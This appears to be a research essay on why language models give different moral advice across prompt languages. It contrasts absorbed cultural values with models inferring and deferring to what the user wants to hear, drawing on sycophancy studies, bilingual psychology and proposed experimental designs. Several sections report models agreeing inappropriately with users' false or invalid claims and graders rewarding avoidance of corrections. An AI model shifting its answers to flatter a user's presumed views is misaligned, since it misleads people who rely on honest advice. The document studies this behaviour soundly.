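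In one experiment, Jin and colleagues asked seven models 1,650 questions in both American and British English. Half were factual and half were about opinions, such as whether drinking alcohol is morally acceptable. All seven models passed the test for implicit personalization, with average similarities between 0.83 and 0.85 for responses to the two versions. Those figures are hard to interpret without knowing how similar a model's responses would be if it received the same prompt twice. Jin and colleagues also describe the effect as strongest in GPT-4, but its similarity was 0.85, so its responses changed no more than the other models' did.

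Another of their experiments comes closer to showing deference. The prompt first said that the user believed something true or false, for example that the earth is round or flat, and then asked an unrelated question, such as whether vaccination causes autism. The false belief lowered GPT-4's accuracy by 7 points, from 89%, and five of the other seven models lost between 7 and 9.5 points. A model would behave like this if it expected a flat-earther to distrust vaccines and gave a matching answer. But author inference could produce the same result, because one falsehood in ordinary text makes another more likely, and a model could continue that pattern without any tendency to please the reader.

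The graph also omits any arrow from the prompt to the response that bypasses both meaning and background. If British text left its own associations in the model, "colour" could activate them without the model guessing anything about the user, and indirect intervention would wrongly attribute the effect to *B*. Translating a prompt is the same kind of intervention on a larger scale, so reading its effect as personalization assumes that the absorbed-values explanation is false.

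An experimenter can avoid that problem by changing what the prompt reveals about the user and keeping the language the same. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) invented two users and gave ChatGPT four opinions for each, on guns, abortion, diversity programmes and vaccination. They stored these in its memory or custom instructions without naming a party, then asked eight questions on other subjects. The answers mentioned "economy" and "local" more often for the user with typically Republican opinions, and "democracy" and "global" more often for the other. This was a small qualitative study of one model, but it suggests that a few opinions are enough for ChatGPT to adjust its answers on other matters.

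### Circumstances, conventions and deference

A model can adapt to its user without giving up its own judgment. Suppose a woman asks in English whether she should leave her husband, who is not violent but makes her unhappy, and the model advises her to leave. When it gets the same question in Hindi, its reply is less favourable to leaving. There are several possible reasons for this difference.

The model may be taking account of her circumstances. It may infer from the Hindi that she probably lives somewhere a divorced woman risks losing her home and her family's support. Suppose it scores the benefit of leaving at 6 points for both speakers, and the harm at 2 points for the English speaker and 8 for the Hindi speaker. The net benefit of leaving is then 4 points for the English speaker and −2 for the Hindi speaker. The model has given her welfare the same weight in both cases, so its values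 have not changed. The advice may still be bad, because she may own a flat and have parents who support her.

The model may instead be following a convention of politeness. In English it might write "I think you should leave him", and in Hindi the equivalent of "it may be worth asking yourself whether this marriage is still good for you". Both replies recommend leaving, but a grader who scores how strongly a reply supports divorce would record a difference. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Preference Data to Personalization* that the social penalty for disagreeing with someone varies between cultures. A roundabout reply in one language can therefore express as much disagreement as a blunt one in another.

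Finally, the model may defer to the opinion it predicts the asker holds. If it predicts that a Hindi speaker believes a wife should be patient, it tells her to be patient, even though it would predict the same consequences for her as for the English speaker. This is the only case in which the predicted opinion itself changes the verdict.

An experimenter can separate these cases by adding to the question. If the question says in both languages that the wife has her own income, an agreement on custody and her parents' support, most of the difference due to circumstances should disappear. Asking for a plain yes or no should remove most of the difference due to politeness. The experimenter can also ask about someone else's marriage, such as whether a colleague in Toronto was wrong to leave her husband. The model can infer little about the colleague's situation from the user's language, but it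 can still infer what the user would like to hear. Any remaining difference could come from deference or from an absorbed value.

If the woman says that marriage is sacred to her, leaving would be a loss to her, and a good adviser would take that into account. This makes it harder to tell whether a model that gives weight to her convictions is deferring to her or advising her well. Deference is easier to identify when the question is whether divorce is wrong in general, because the answer doesn't depend on what she wants to hear.

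*Whose Norms?* (2026) examined how models reason when a personal preference conflicts with a cultural norm. The models relaxed the norm mainly when the preference was mutual, when little was at stake, or when the prompt framed the preference as a matter of comfort, autonomy or practicality. If a Hindi speaker says she wants to leave, a model may therefore still rely partly on what it has inferred about her culture.

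### How researchers measure sycophancy

*Sycophancy Claims About Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) traces the use of the term "sycophancy" in AI research to work by Ethan Perez and colleagues in 2022. Perez's team opened prompts with short biographies, such as that of a 38-year-old doctoral candidate at MIT, and checked whether the model's answers moved towards that person's likely views. Larger models repeated the user's preferred answer more often. A year later, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues tested five assistants on free-form tasks and looked for replies that matched the user's views, gave way to the user on facts or copied the user's mistakes.

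Researchers have since also asked models "Are you sure?" to see whether they abandon a correct answer, put misleading words or pictures into prompts, and used a second model to label the replies.

Batzner and colleagues object that researchers call models' replies sycophantic too freely. The word implies insincere flattery to gain favour, but none of the studies they reviewed measured whether people perceive the replies that way. Using biographies also makes sycophancy hard to distinguish from personalization, since a biography can contain facts that ought to change the answer. Batzner and colleagues recommend more neutral terms, such as "agreeableness bias", when no one has studied how people perceive the replies.

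"I am from India" could change advice about a marriage simply by telling the model about the user's circumstances. Asking users for their impressions would help less, because someone who gets a deferential answer in Hindi cannot see what the model would have written in Russian. One can also define sycophancy without reference to motive, as a shift towards the user's presumed view without a relevant reason for the shift. A researcher who uses that definition has to show that there was no such reason.

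### Separating a reasonable update from an excessive one

A user's opinion is sometimes relevant evidence. If someone in Cairo says that guests there should take off their shoes, a model has reason to become more confident that they should. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) try to measure how much of a model's shift toward a user's opinion goes beyond what that evidence justifies.

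Atwell and colleagues ask a model for the probability of some outcome in three conditions. In the abstract condition, the prompt contains no one's opinion. In the third-party condition, it includes a named person's belief that the outcome will occur. In the user condition, the same belief is the user's, introduced by "I believe". The difference between the abstract and third-party conditions measures how the model responds to an opinion regardless of whether the user holds it. Any further shift in the user condition occurs because the opinion is the user's, and they count this shift as sycophancy towards the user.

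They also check each probability against the model's other estimates. For an outcome *X* and a piece of evidence *E*, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the model should reach:

P\*(X | E) = P(E | X)P(X) / [P(E | X)P(X) + P(E | not X)P(not X)].

The model itself estimates every term on the right. Suppose it initially gives a 50% chance that an action is acceptable, and puts the probability of the evidence at 60% if the action is acceptable and 30% if it is not. Its updated estimate should then be 67%. If it gives 70% with no opinion in the prompt, 75% when a third party approves of the action and 85% when the user does, then approval from the user instead of a third party raises its overestimate from 8 points to 18.

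A model that updates too little might give 55% with no opinion in the prompt and 65% when the user approves. The second answer is closer to 67%, but only by accident. Atwell and colleagues found that sycophancy generally increased models' error when they were already updating too far and reduced it when they were not updating far enough. A test that only checks whether the final answer looks reasonable would therefore miss some sycophancy.

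The tasks were forecasting how conversations would end, judging whether actions were moral, and judging whether behaviour was acceptable in a given country. In all six models for which they report this comparison, "I believe" had a significantly larger effect than a third party's belief. Converted from log odds to percentages, the smallest of the six effects, in Claude Haiku 4.5, would raise a 50% estimate to 52%, and the largest, in a Llama model with one billion parameters, would raise it to 76%.

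For GPT-4o-mini, about four-fifths of the total shift also appeared when the opinion was a third party's. Comparing answers only with and without the user's opinion would have counted the whole shift as sycophancy. Some of the rest may also be reasonable, since users often know more than a stranger about the matter they raise. Bayes' rule tests only whether a model updates consistently, so a model could start from a prejudiced estimate and still pass.

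### From preference data to user profiles

The prompts in *BASIL* state the asker's opinion outright. When only the prompt language changes, the model has to infer that opinion, and training must have given it a reason to follow what it infers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined both conditions, though only in English. They count agreement as sycophantic only when the user's claim called for correction, qualification or resistance.

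They first looked at three datasets in which people judged which of two or more responses was better. In HH-RLHF, which Anthropic collected from paid workers, the preferred response agreed with the user more than the alternative did in 35.5% of comparisons and less in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on models' responses, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, whose annotators came from five countries. In all three, the most common outcome was that the responses agreed with the user equally.

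The gap also depended on what the user had claimed. When the user made an invalid claim about morality or other people, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable response by 23.4 points, but Community Alignment's annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Human feedback can therefore reward deference on moral matters, depending on who gives it and what they are judging.

Automatic graders can also make a model more likely to agree with the asker. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values that seemed likely to favour agreement, such as supportiveness, and had Claude Opus write grading instructions for each. They did not mention sycophancy in their request, yet Opus's instructions for social harmony were to reward responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They then trained a small Llama model on these instructions, and on others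 that favoured the opposite of each value. The model agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of responses after the first kind of training and 36.9% after the second. The difference is modest, and values picked at random had effects in both directions. Still, a developer who asks a grader to reward respect for the user's culture might create a similar incentive by mistake.

The last experiment tested what models do with information about a user. The researchers wrote 3,298 messages, each making a claim suited to one of 953 invented people, and tested 14 models on them under the same set of conditions. In the baseline condition, the model received only the message. In two others, it first received a one-paragraph profile of either the person the researchers wrote the message for or someone as different as possible in age, gender, occupation, politics and ethnicity. Other conditions put a long conversation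 before the message.

| What came before the user's message | Change in inappropriate agreement (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Baseline |
| Matching profile | +6.97 |
| Profile of a very different person | +0.35 (not significant) |
| Long conversation about maths, science and coding | −1.45 |
| Long conversation with the matching person | +1.7 |
| Long conversation with a very different person | +2.2 |

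The mismatched profile had almost no effect on average, so a profile alone does not make models more agreeable. The matching profile increased inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, by between 0.3 points (Claude Opus 4.6) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini). This is consistent with models using the profile to infer what the user wants to hear. But a matching profile may also make a claim more credible, because it seems to come from someone who would know. Accepting the claim too readily would also be a mistake, but a different one from deferring to the user.

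In long conversations, however, a chat with someone other than the user increased agreement at least as much as a chat with the user. Personal conversation therefore seems to make models more agreeable whoever the user is.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also varied how open the user seemed to disagreement. Without any profile, the models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0% of messages from users who invited it. This difference looks like an effect of what the users seemed to expect, although the two groups of messages also made different claims. The profiles offer weaker support, because when the models had the matching profile, they agreed no more with users whose descriptions suggested they wanted agreement than with users who welcomed being challenged.

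These results do not show how large the effect would be for a Hindi speaker asking about divorce, because the profiles were explicit and much more detailed than the clue a language provides. The method also needs a reference judgment about each claim, so it leaves out questions of value that have no such judgment.

### Knowing what a user expects and answering to it

A model can infer a user's background without using it in its answers. Jin and colleagues raise this possibility, and *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026) later reported it. Its experiments compared a neutral conversation, one with culture-specific details, and one with both those details and the words "I am from ...". Evidence that a model can guess a user's country from the prompt is therefore not enough to show that the guess affects its moral answers.

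Researchers could ask the model to predict the opinions of its Arabic-speaking and English-speaking users on a hundred questions, then check whether its own answers in the two languages differ most where the predictions do. A close match would fit both explanations. The model could be inferring what its audience expects, or the same Arabic text could have taught it both what Arabic speakers think and what to answer in Arabic.

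A more informative experiment would change the expectation by adding the same sentence to the Arabic and English prompts, such as "I see nothing wrong with divorce, and neither does my family". If the original difference between the languages came from what the model expected the user to think, the two answers should now converge. If the Arabic answer remained stricter, something other than that expectation would have to explain the difference. The added sentence should be fairly mild, because a forceful one could push both answers to the end of the scale and hide any effect of the language.

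The experimenter should also separate what the user believes from what the user wants to hear. An Arabic speaker could say that she disapproves of divorce but ask for the best case against her view, or for an honest verdict whether or not she will like it. A model that answers to her expectations should change its answer in response, while one that has absorbed the views of Arabic writers should change its answer less. But a model might comply only because it follows instructions, so the experimenter should check whether the same request changes the English answer as much. Researchers can avoid adding words to the prompt by editing the model's internal representation of the user, if they can find it.

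## Why a change of language alone cannot decide between the two

Psychologists met this problem in bilingual people long before it arose with language models. When a woman from Hong Kong answers a questionnaire differently in English and in Chinese, she may be drawing on values she learned through each language, or she may be adjusting to the reader she expects in each. Psychologists call such changes cultural frame switching, and the term covers both possibilities. *The impact of cultural frame switching on wellbeing*, a systematic review, describes it both as activating one culture's knowledge in response to cues and as actively fitting one's self-concept, emotions and behaviour to the surrounding culture.

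### Experiments with bilingual people

Bond and Yang (1982), in *Ethnic Affirmation versus Cross-Cultural Accommodation*, compared how bilinguals in Hong Kong answered a questionnaire in Chinese and in English. English made the answers more Western on some questions and more Chinese on others.

The simplest version of either explanation fails to predict the answers that became more Chinese in English. Both values tied to English and a wish to please an English-speaking reader should have made them more Western. But people may stress that they are Chinese because they expect a foreigner to read the form, so an audience can push answers in either direction.

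Chen and Bond (2010), in *Two languages, two personalities?*, varied the audience directly. Students in Hong Kong talked in Cantonese and in English with Chinese and white interviewers, and observers rated the students' personalities. According to MPI TalkLing's *Do bilinguals switch between personalities when they switch languages?*, a Max Planck Institute explainer, the students seemed more extraverted, open and assertive in English than in Cantonese when the interviewer was Chinese, but came across that way in both languages when the interviewer was white. Scientific American's *Polyglots Might Have Multiple Personalities* adds that the interviewer's ethnicity mattered whichever language they spoke.

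This design shows that the listener can change people's behaviour while the language stays the same, but it is less clear what the language does. The students behaved differently in English even when they could see that the interviewer was Chinese, so English did more than reveal the listener's ethnicity. It may have activated a set of values. It may also have changed their idea of the occasion, if two Chinese people in Hong Kong are more likely to speak English to each other in a seminar or a job interview, where assertiveness helps. Language had no visible effect with white interviewers, but the students may already have been as assertive as they were going to get, so this does not show that language stops mattering once the listener is known.

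Chen and Bond suggest that using a second language reminds people of their beliefs about its speakers, especially about the speakers' typical personality. Someone guessing what an English-speaking listener expects would use the same beliefs, so their explanation fits audience inference at least as well as absorbed values.

The shifts also affect what people do. In *The conscientiousness paradox* (Chen, Lam and colleagues, 2014), bilinguals in Hong Kong rated themselves as more competent and conscientious in English than in Chinese. When the researchers varied both the spoken language and the interviewer's ethnicity, the participants conveyed their competence differently, and both their self-ratings and observers' ratings changed.

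#### Tests that are hard to fake

If bilinguals deliberately tailor their answers, language should have a smaller effect on a test that is hard to control. Ogunnaike, Dunham and Banaji (2010), in *The language of implicit preferences*, used the Implicit Association Test, which infers a preference from how quickly and accurately people sort names and words. Participants in Morocco used two keys to sort names as Moroccan or French and words as good or bad. Moroccan names shared a key with good words in one block and with bad words in another. A positive score means that a participant sorted better when Moroccan names shared a key with good words, and zero means no preference.

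Each participant took the test in both Arabic and French. The 39 people in the analysis averaged 0.37 in Arabic, a clear preference for Moroccan names, and 0.03 in French, almost no preference. In an online experiment, 38 Spanish–English bilinguals in the United States averaged 0.15 in favour of Hispanic names in Spanish and −0.09 in English. The mean effect of language across the two experiments was 0.72 standard deviations (*d* = 0.72).

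The same people took both tests within minutes, so differences between speakers of the two languages cannot explain the result, though they might in Anthropic's study of real conversations. A deliberate effort to be polite is also an unlikely explanation, because in Morocco the experimenter asked for consent in French whatever the language of the test, and in the American experiment participants worked online. The effect was no larger in people who said they preferred one language or its speakers, although such small samples could have missed a modest correlation. The researchers excluded 20 of 59 participants in Morocco and 31 of 69 in the United States, mostly because of interrupted, incomplete or careless tests.

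Still, an implicit test doesn't remove the audience. Lowery, Hardin and Sinclair (2001), in *Social influence effects on automatic racial prejudice*, found that white Americans showed less automatic prejudice when the experimenter was Black than when the experimenter was white. If people adjust to the person in the room without meaning to, they might also adjust to the audience they imagine for an Arabic test. Ogunnaike and colleagues leave the mechanism open, suggesting that a language may carry favourable associations with its speakers, or that using it may make someone a member of that group during the task.

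#### Assigning people a language

Medvedev, Davenport and colleagues (2024) measured effort instead of attitudes in *The motivating effect of monetary over psychological incentives is stronger in WEIRD cultures* (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic). They randomly assigned 2,065 bilingual people in India to do a task in Hindi or English. Participants judged whether pictures showed a building and could stop early without losing their basic pay. Some could earn more by judging more pictures, while others got a message about what participants normally do. Those offered extra money judged more pictures than those who got the message, by 52% in English but only 27% in Hindi.

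Randomly assigning the language rules out the possibility that people who care more about money choose English. But Medvedev and colleagues warn that assigning someone English is not the same as assigning them American or British culture. English is the main language of higher education in India, and it may bring to mind work and status. Measuring effort does not rule out audience effects either. A participant might do more unpaid work in Hindi because the request seems to come from someone like her.

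These experiments show that people's responses can change considerably with the language, that the audience also matters, and that a language carries information about the occasion. None of them isolates values that a language activates regardless of who is listening.

### Where the comparison with models breaks down

The students in Hong Kong could see their interviewers, so the language was one of many clues about who was asking. A model that receives only a translated question has little evidence about the user except the language, so its guess about the audience may depend on the language much more than a person's does. If an experimenter wants to tell the model who is asking, she normally has to write that in one of the languages she is comparing.

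A bilingual woman from Hong Kong remains Chinese in both languages, and she may want a foreigner to know it. A model did not grow up in any one country, and it has learned to continue text by people of many nationalities. So when a model's answers move away from the culture associated with the prompt language, as DeepSeek's answers on hierarchy did in Chinese, we cannot assume that it is asserting an identity as a person might.

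Psychologists use implicit tests to catch responses that a person finds hard to control. These tests have no clear counterpart for models. Researchers can read the probabilities a model gives to each option before it writes anything, but post-training changes those probabilities too, so they do not reveal an underlying view that post-training left untouched.

Models are easier to study than bilingual people in other ways. A person who has just taken a test in Arabic may remember it when she takes the same test in French, so Ogunnaike and colleagues varied the order. An experimenter can start a model fresh for every prompt, ask the same question a thousand times and change a single sentence. She can also compare a model before and after post-training or edit its internal activations, whereas psychologists cannot repeat a bilingual person's childhood with one language removed.

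### A simple causal model

The difficulty is easier to see in a formula. Suppose a chatbot rates how acceptable divorce is from 1 (never) to 5 (always), and write its score as

score = baseline + *c* × *L* + *a* × *q*.

Here *L* is 0 in English and 1 in language B, and *q* is the model's estimate of the probability that the asker expects answers typical of culture B. The cluster effect, *c*, is how much language B changes the score, whoever is asking. The audience effect, *a*, is how much the score would change if the model went from being sure the asker does not expect such answers to being sure they do.

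The language enters this formula twice, through *L* and through its influence on *q*. Translating the prompt changes both, so the language-only shift is

*c* + *a* × (*q* in language B − *q* in English).

Suppose the baseline score is 4, and *q* is 0.1 for an English prompt and 0.7 for a prompt in B. In a pure cluster model, *c* is −0.6 and *a* is 0, so the score falls from 4.0 to 3.4. In a pure audience model, *c* is 0 and *a* is −1, so the score falls from 3.9 to 3.3. The fall is 0.6 in both models. A mixture with *c* = −0.3 and *a* = −0.5 also produces a fall of 0.6, as do infinitely many other combinations of *c* and *a*.

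Repeating the question gives a more precise estimate of the −0.6, but it doesn't show how much of the shift comes from the cluster effect and how much from the audience effect. Adding languages doesn't help either. Even if a researcher knew *q* exactly in every language, each new language would add one measured shift and one unknown cluster effect. With ten languages besides English, she would have ten shifts but eleven unknowns, made up of ten cluster effects and one audience effect. She would need a further assumption, such as that two of the languages have the same cluster effect.

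A better approach is to set *q* independently of the language. Suppose the user says she comes from the country where people speak B, and the model becomes certain, in both languages, that she expects culture-B answers. The remaining gap between the languages, called the language residual, is −0.6 in the cluster model and zero in the audience model.

| What the model knows about the user | *q* in English | *q* in B | Pure cluster model, English to B | Pure audience model, English to B |
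|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the prompt language | 0.1 | 0.7 | 4.0 to 3.4 (−0.6) | 3.9 to 3.3 (−0.6) |
| Her country, with the same effect in both languages | 1 | 1 | 4.0 to 3.4 (−0.6) | 3.0 to 3.0 (0) |
| Her country, with less effect in English | 0.8 | 1 | 4.0 to 3.4 (−0.6) | 3.2 to 3.0 (−0.2) |

In the last row, stating the country raises *q* to only 0.8 in English, so the audience model has a gap of −0.2 even though it contains no cluster. A researcher who assumed that the statement had fixed the audience would attribute a third of the original shift to absorbed values.

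A model that responds to the statement this way is not necessarily making a mistake. A user's language can still be informative when the model knows her country, because people who write to a chatbot in English may differ from their compatriots who write in B. In India, for example, people who write in English may be more likely to have been to university, and they may expect different advice about divorce.

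The same problem arises if the user says she is Swedish. The statement might leave *q* at 0.1 in English and lower it only from 0.7 to 0.3 in B, perhaps because a Swede who writes in B may have family where B is spoken. The audience model would again have a gap of −0.2. In both cases the language still shifts *q* in the same direction as before, so an imperfect statement of identity tends to make an audience effect look like a cluster.

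#### Other ways to misread a gap

Stating the user's identity can also hide the effect of a cluster of values the model absorbed from Hindi text. "I am from India", written in English, might activate part of that cluster. If it activated 70% of the cluster, while the Hindi prompt already activated all of it, the gap between the Hindi and English answers would shrink from −0.6 to −0.18. A researcher would then conclude that most of the original shift came from the audience, when none of it did.

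The audience effect may also differ in size between languages. Suppose there is no cluster, but *a* is −0.5 in English and −1 in language B. Even if the model is certain of the asker's expectations in both languages, it scores 3.5 in English and 3.0 in B. This could happen if raters of the model's answers in B rewarded agreement more than raters of its English answers did.

The language people use may affect how much they adapt as well as what they adapt to. *Does language affect personality perception?* (Chen, Benet-Martínez and Ng, 2013) reports four studies of Chinese–English bilinguals. Participants' personalities varied more when they used Chinese than when they used English, both in their own ratings and in observers'. Participants also scored higher in Chinese on dialectical thinking, a style of thought that tolerates contradiction and expects change, and those who scored higher varied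 more across contexts.

The experimenter has to vary the stated identity within each language to find such a difference. If an Indian user and a Swedish user get answers 0.5 points apart in English and 1 point apart in Hindi, the model adapts more to the stated identity in Hindi. The formula then needs a separate *a* for each language, and the gap at one fixed identity no longer equals *c*.

Finally, *c* includes effects other than values. A mistranslated word, a tendency to avoid the ends of the scale or a poor grasp of the language would also change the score, regardless of who is asking. A language residual may therefore reflect an absorbed value cluster, but the earlier checks on translation, comprehension and grading still apply.

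### Guessing who is writing

A model might also use the language to infer who would be writing the text it is continuing. This author inference is natural for a base model, which has learned to predict what particular kinds of writers write.

Suppose a base model has to continue two Arabic letters, each advising a young woman who wants to move in with her boyfriend. In one, an aunt who has always lived in Cairo writes to a niece who grew up in Stockholm. In the other, a Swedish aunt who learned Arabic as an adult writes to a niece who has never left Cairo. If Arabic activates a conservative cluster of values regardless of context, both letters should be stern. If the model bases the advice on the writer's background, only the Egyptian aunt's letter should be stern. If it bases the advice on what the reader expects, only the letter to the niece in Cairo should be stern.

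Post-training teaches a chat model to write as an assistant, but it may not determine what that assistant is like in Arabic. The model might predict the answers of an advice service in Cairo. If so, telling it that the user is Swedish could leave the answer just as strict, since a Swede can consult an Egyptian service. The experimenter would find that language still affected the answer and might attribute this to absorbed values. To test this, she could keep the language and the user the same but describe the assistant as the work of a Swedish family counselling service. The model might also change its answer just to comply with that instruction, so she should give it in English as well and compare the two changes.

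Ogunnaike and colleagues suggest that speaking a language makes someone a temporary member of a group, an idea similar to author inference. A Moroccan who takes the test in French, for example, may respond a little more as a French speaker would, without trying to please anyone.

To include this route in the formula, one can add *b* × *r*, where *r* is the probability the model assigns to the author holding views typical of culture B and *b* is the author's effect on the score. Translating the prompt changes *L*, *q* and *r* at once, so one would have to estimate three effects from a single shift in the score.

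#### Writers already adjust to their readers

Author inference can be hard to separate from the other two explanations because people adapt what they write to their readers. A columnist may soften a view that would offend subscribers, and a son may leave his girlfriend out of a letter to his grandmother. Text in any language therefore already contains such adjustments before a developer trains a model to please people.

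Suppose that 50 of 100 writers in language B disapprove of cohabitation and the other 50 see nothing wrong with it. Twenty of the tolerant writers expect their readers to disapprove, so they express disapproval too. A model trained on this text will predict disapproval 70% of the time, although only 50% of the writers disapprove. If it does so for every reader, it will give the same answers when a Swede asks. By that test, it has absorbed a cluster of cultural values, but some of the disapproval it learned came from the writers' guesses about their readers.

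Now suppose the same 20 people write frankly on a forum for emigrants. The model can predict the text better if it learns that writers hold back in front of readers at home and speak freely to readers abroad. It will then predict different answers for the two audiences, even if no rater has ever rewarded it for agreeing with a user. So an audience effect in a base model would not be surprising, and it would not show that the model is generally sycophantic.

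Comparing a base model with the chat model built from it can still show what post-training added. The comparison cannot cleanly attribute values to pretraining and accommodation of the audience to post-training, because each stage can produce both. A researcher also has to specify the reader in the text given to the base model, or its answers may reflect whatever reader is usual for that language.

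### Can a habit of adapting be a value?

Many societies consider it a moral failing to contradict a guest or boast in front of friends. A model could learn norms like these from text in a given language, and they would affect its answers even to questions that have nothing to do with manners. This makes it harder to tell whether the model has absorbed a value or is adjusting to its audience.

*Hablo Inglés y Español* (Rodríguez-Arauz, Ramírez-Esparza and colleagues, 2017) discusses an earlier finding by Ramírez-Esparza's team that Spanish–English bilinguals of Mexican descent rated themselves as more agreeable in English than in Spanish. This was puzzling because Mexican culture is known for *simpatía*, a norm of kindness, respect and avoiding conflict. The team's explanation was that *simpatía* includes modesty, and that reading the questions in Spanish made people feel they should be modest,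 so they gave themselves less credit for being agreeable. Spanish may have brought out the value and, as a result, lowered the score that was supposed to measure it.

In a 2017 study, Rodríguez-Arauz and colleagues asked 193 Mexican-American bilinguals to describe their personality for 15 minutes in one language and again about a week later in the other. Themes associated with American culture were more prominent in English, and themes associated with Mexican culture were more prominent in Spanish. One student wrote in English about her dedication to learning and good grades. In Spanish she described herself as a faithful daughter, girlfriend and friend. Both descriptions could be true, and she could rank study and family in the same order in both languages. Likewise, when a model puts good manners first in Chinese and tolerance first in English, the prompt language may be changing what the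 model mentions rather than what it treats as important.

Norms of expression can lead bilinguals to voice a feeling in the language where the words feel weaker to them. The paper *Inside the kaleidoscope* describes Chinese–English bilinguals in the United States who felt that emotional expressions were stronger in Mandarin but still preferred to say things such as "I love you" in English, because they saw the social constraints as looser there. Counting how often they say such things in each language would therefore be a misleading measure of how strong the words feel to them.

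One could argue from these cases that audience inference is just another absorbed value. Perhaps Hindi text taught the model that a good adviser respects the views of the person she advises, and prompts in Hindi activate that lesson. The habit would then meet most of the conditions for a value cluster, because the model would have learned it from text in one language and would apply it to every user who writes in that language.

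But the verdicts would still depend on the user. If Hindi makes a model more deferential without making it more conservative, switching from English to Hindi will make its answer about divorce stricter for a traditional user in Lucknow and more tolerant for a Swede who has told the model that she approves of divorce. If Hindi instead activated a belief that divorce is wrong, the answer would become stricter for both. In the formula, an absorbed habit of deference changes *a*, while an absorbed view of divorce changes *c*.

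It therefore makes sense to say that the model absorbed the habit of pleasing people and inferred which verdict would please them. If researchers called both of these a value cluster, they could redescribe any audience effect as an absorbed value of pleasing people, and no experiment could tell the two explanations apart. A modesty norm that makes the model play down its own merits to everyone does count as a value cluster, because it shifts the model's answers in the same direction whoever is asking.

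The distinction also affects what a developer should do. Training on more Hindi text by writers who accept divorce might weaken an absorbed view of divorce, but it would do little to change a habit of agreeing with whoever asks. To change that habit, the developer would have to train on cases where a good answer in Hindi disagrees with the user.

### Predictions for each test

The table below gives the predictions for cases in which only one route operates. It assumes that an intervention changes what the experimenter meant to change, and that translation and grading are sound. A real model may combine all three routes in proportions that vary by topic.

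The predictions are least certain when the model reads one language and answers in another. An Arabic question might activate a cluster of absorbed values while the model reads it, even if the model then reasons and answers in English. Audience inference makes a firmer prediction, because the user wrote in Arabic whatever language the model uses afterwards. But a request for an answer in English is also evidence about the user, so the experimenter should give the same reason for it in every condition, such as a colleague who reads only English.

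| Test | Absorbed value cluster | Audience inference | Author inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate the prompt and change nothing else | Answer shifts | Answer shifts | Answer shifts |
| Change the user's stated identity within one language | Little change | Answer shifts | Little change, unless the user's identity also suggests a different author |
| Change the language while the stated identity stays the same | Gap remains | Gap shrinks, and disappears if expectations are equal in both languages | Gap remains unless the author is also specified |
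| Change the stated author but keep the language and reader | Little change | Little change | Answer shifts |
| Separate the language read from the language of reasoning and reply | Answer mainly follows the language in which the model reasons or replies | Answer follows the language in which the user wrote | Answer mainly follows the language of the reply |
| Compare a base model with its chat model | Shift already present in the base model | Shift grows if post-training rewards agreement | Shift present in the base model, and weaker if post-training fixes one author for all languages |
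| Edit the model's internal representation of the user | Little change | Answer shifts in either language | Little change |
| Look for internal representations of values with user and author fixed | They differ between languages, and editing them changes the answer | They differ little between languages | They differ little between languages |

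## Crossing the prompt language with a stated identity

To separate the two explanations, an experimenter can vary the prompt language and the user's stated identity independently. For example, a model could be asked in English and in Arabic whether it is wrong for an unmarried couple to live together. There would be six conditions, because in each language the user could say they are from Egypt, say they are from the United States, or say nothing about themselves.

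Comparing the two cells with no stated identity shows how much the answer shifts when only the language changes. Adding "I am from Egypt" to the English prompt shows how much a stated identity shifts the answer when the language stays the same. Adding "I am from the United States" instead checks the starting point, because the answer should change little if the model already assumes that people who write in English are American.

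When a user says she is from Egypt in both English and Arabic, the difference between the two answers is the language residual for Egyptians. Many studies omit the Arabic prompt from a self-described American, in which the language and the stated identity suggest different cultures. Without that prompt, the experimenter cannot tell whether Arabic activates stricter values or makes the model adapt more to whoever is asking, because either would make the answer to an Egyptian stricter in Arabic.

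| What happens in the model | Answer to an Egyptian in Arabic, compared with English | Answer to an American in Arabic, compared with English |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic activates stricter values | Stricter | Stricter |
| The model adapts to the user equally in both languages | Same | Same |
| The model adapts to the user more in Arabic | Stricter | More tolerant |

The last row assumes that the model expects Americans to want a more tolerant answer than it would otherwise give. The American could say in both the Arabic and English prompts that she is learning Arabic at college and has no family in the region, so that the model doesn't guess that she has Egyptian parents.

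### Ten dilemmas in ten countries

*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, April 2026) reports an audit that covers part of this grid for ten countries. It used ten personal dilemmas, each ending "What should I do?" In one, an eldest child has a job offer abroad while ageing parents need support at home. In another, a newly married woman's husband and both families want her to give up her career. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each answered every version once.

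The four conditions combined a prompt in English or the local language with either a sentence such as "I am from India" or no mention of a country. The English prompt without a country was run only once per dilemma and model, labeled as the United States, which gave 30 answers. The other three conditions each covered Nigeria, India, China, Russia, Brazil, Mexico, South Korea, Germany and Japan, which added 810 answers, for a total of 840 with no refusals.

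Two other models, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3, graded each answer from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist), and Jeripity Venkata averaged their marks. The main finding was that the advice averaged 0.76 points more individualist than WVS results for the same countries. That figure is doubtful because several of the national benchmarks are exactly 1 or 5, which the stated method would produce only if everyone surveyed in that country had chosen the most extreme answer.

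The language residual compares a local-language answer with an English answer to the same dilemma when the user names the same country in both, so those benchmarks cancel out. The intervals below are rough estimates calculated from the reported p-values.

| Model | Language residual (local language minus English) | p | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.144 | 0.017 | −0.26 to −0.03 |
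| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.139 | 0.034 | +0.01 to +0.27 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.094 | 0.097 | −0.02 to +0.21 |

These differences are small. Claude's residual would result if one of the two graders marked 26 of the 90 local-language answers a point lower than their English counterparts and everything else stayed the same.

Jeripity Venkata interprets the residuals as evidence of three mechanisms. In this interpretation, the local language makes Claude more collectivist and Gemini more individualist, while GPT-5.4 follows the stated country regardless of the language, a pattern the paper calls "sycophancy to stated identity".

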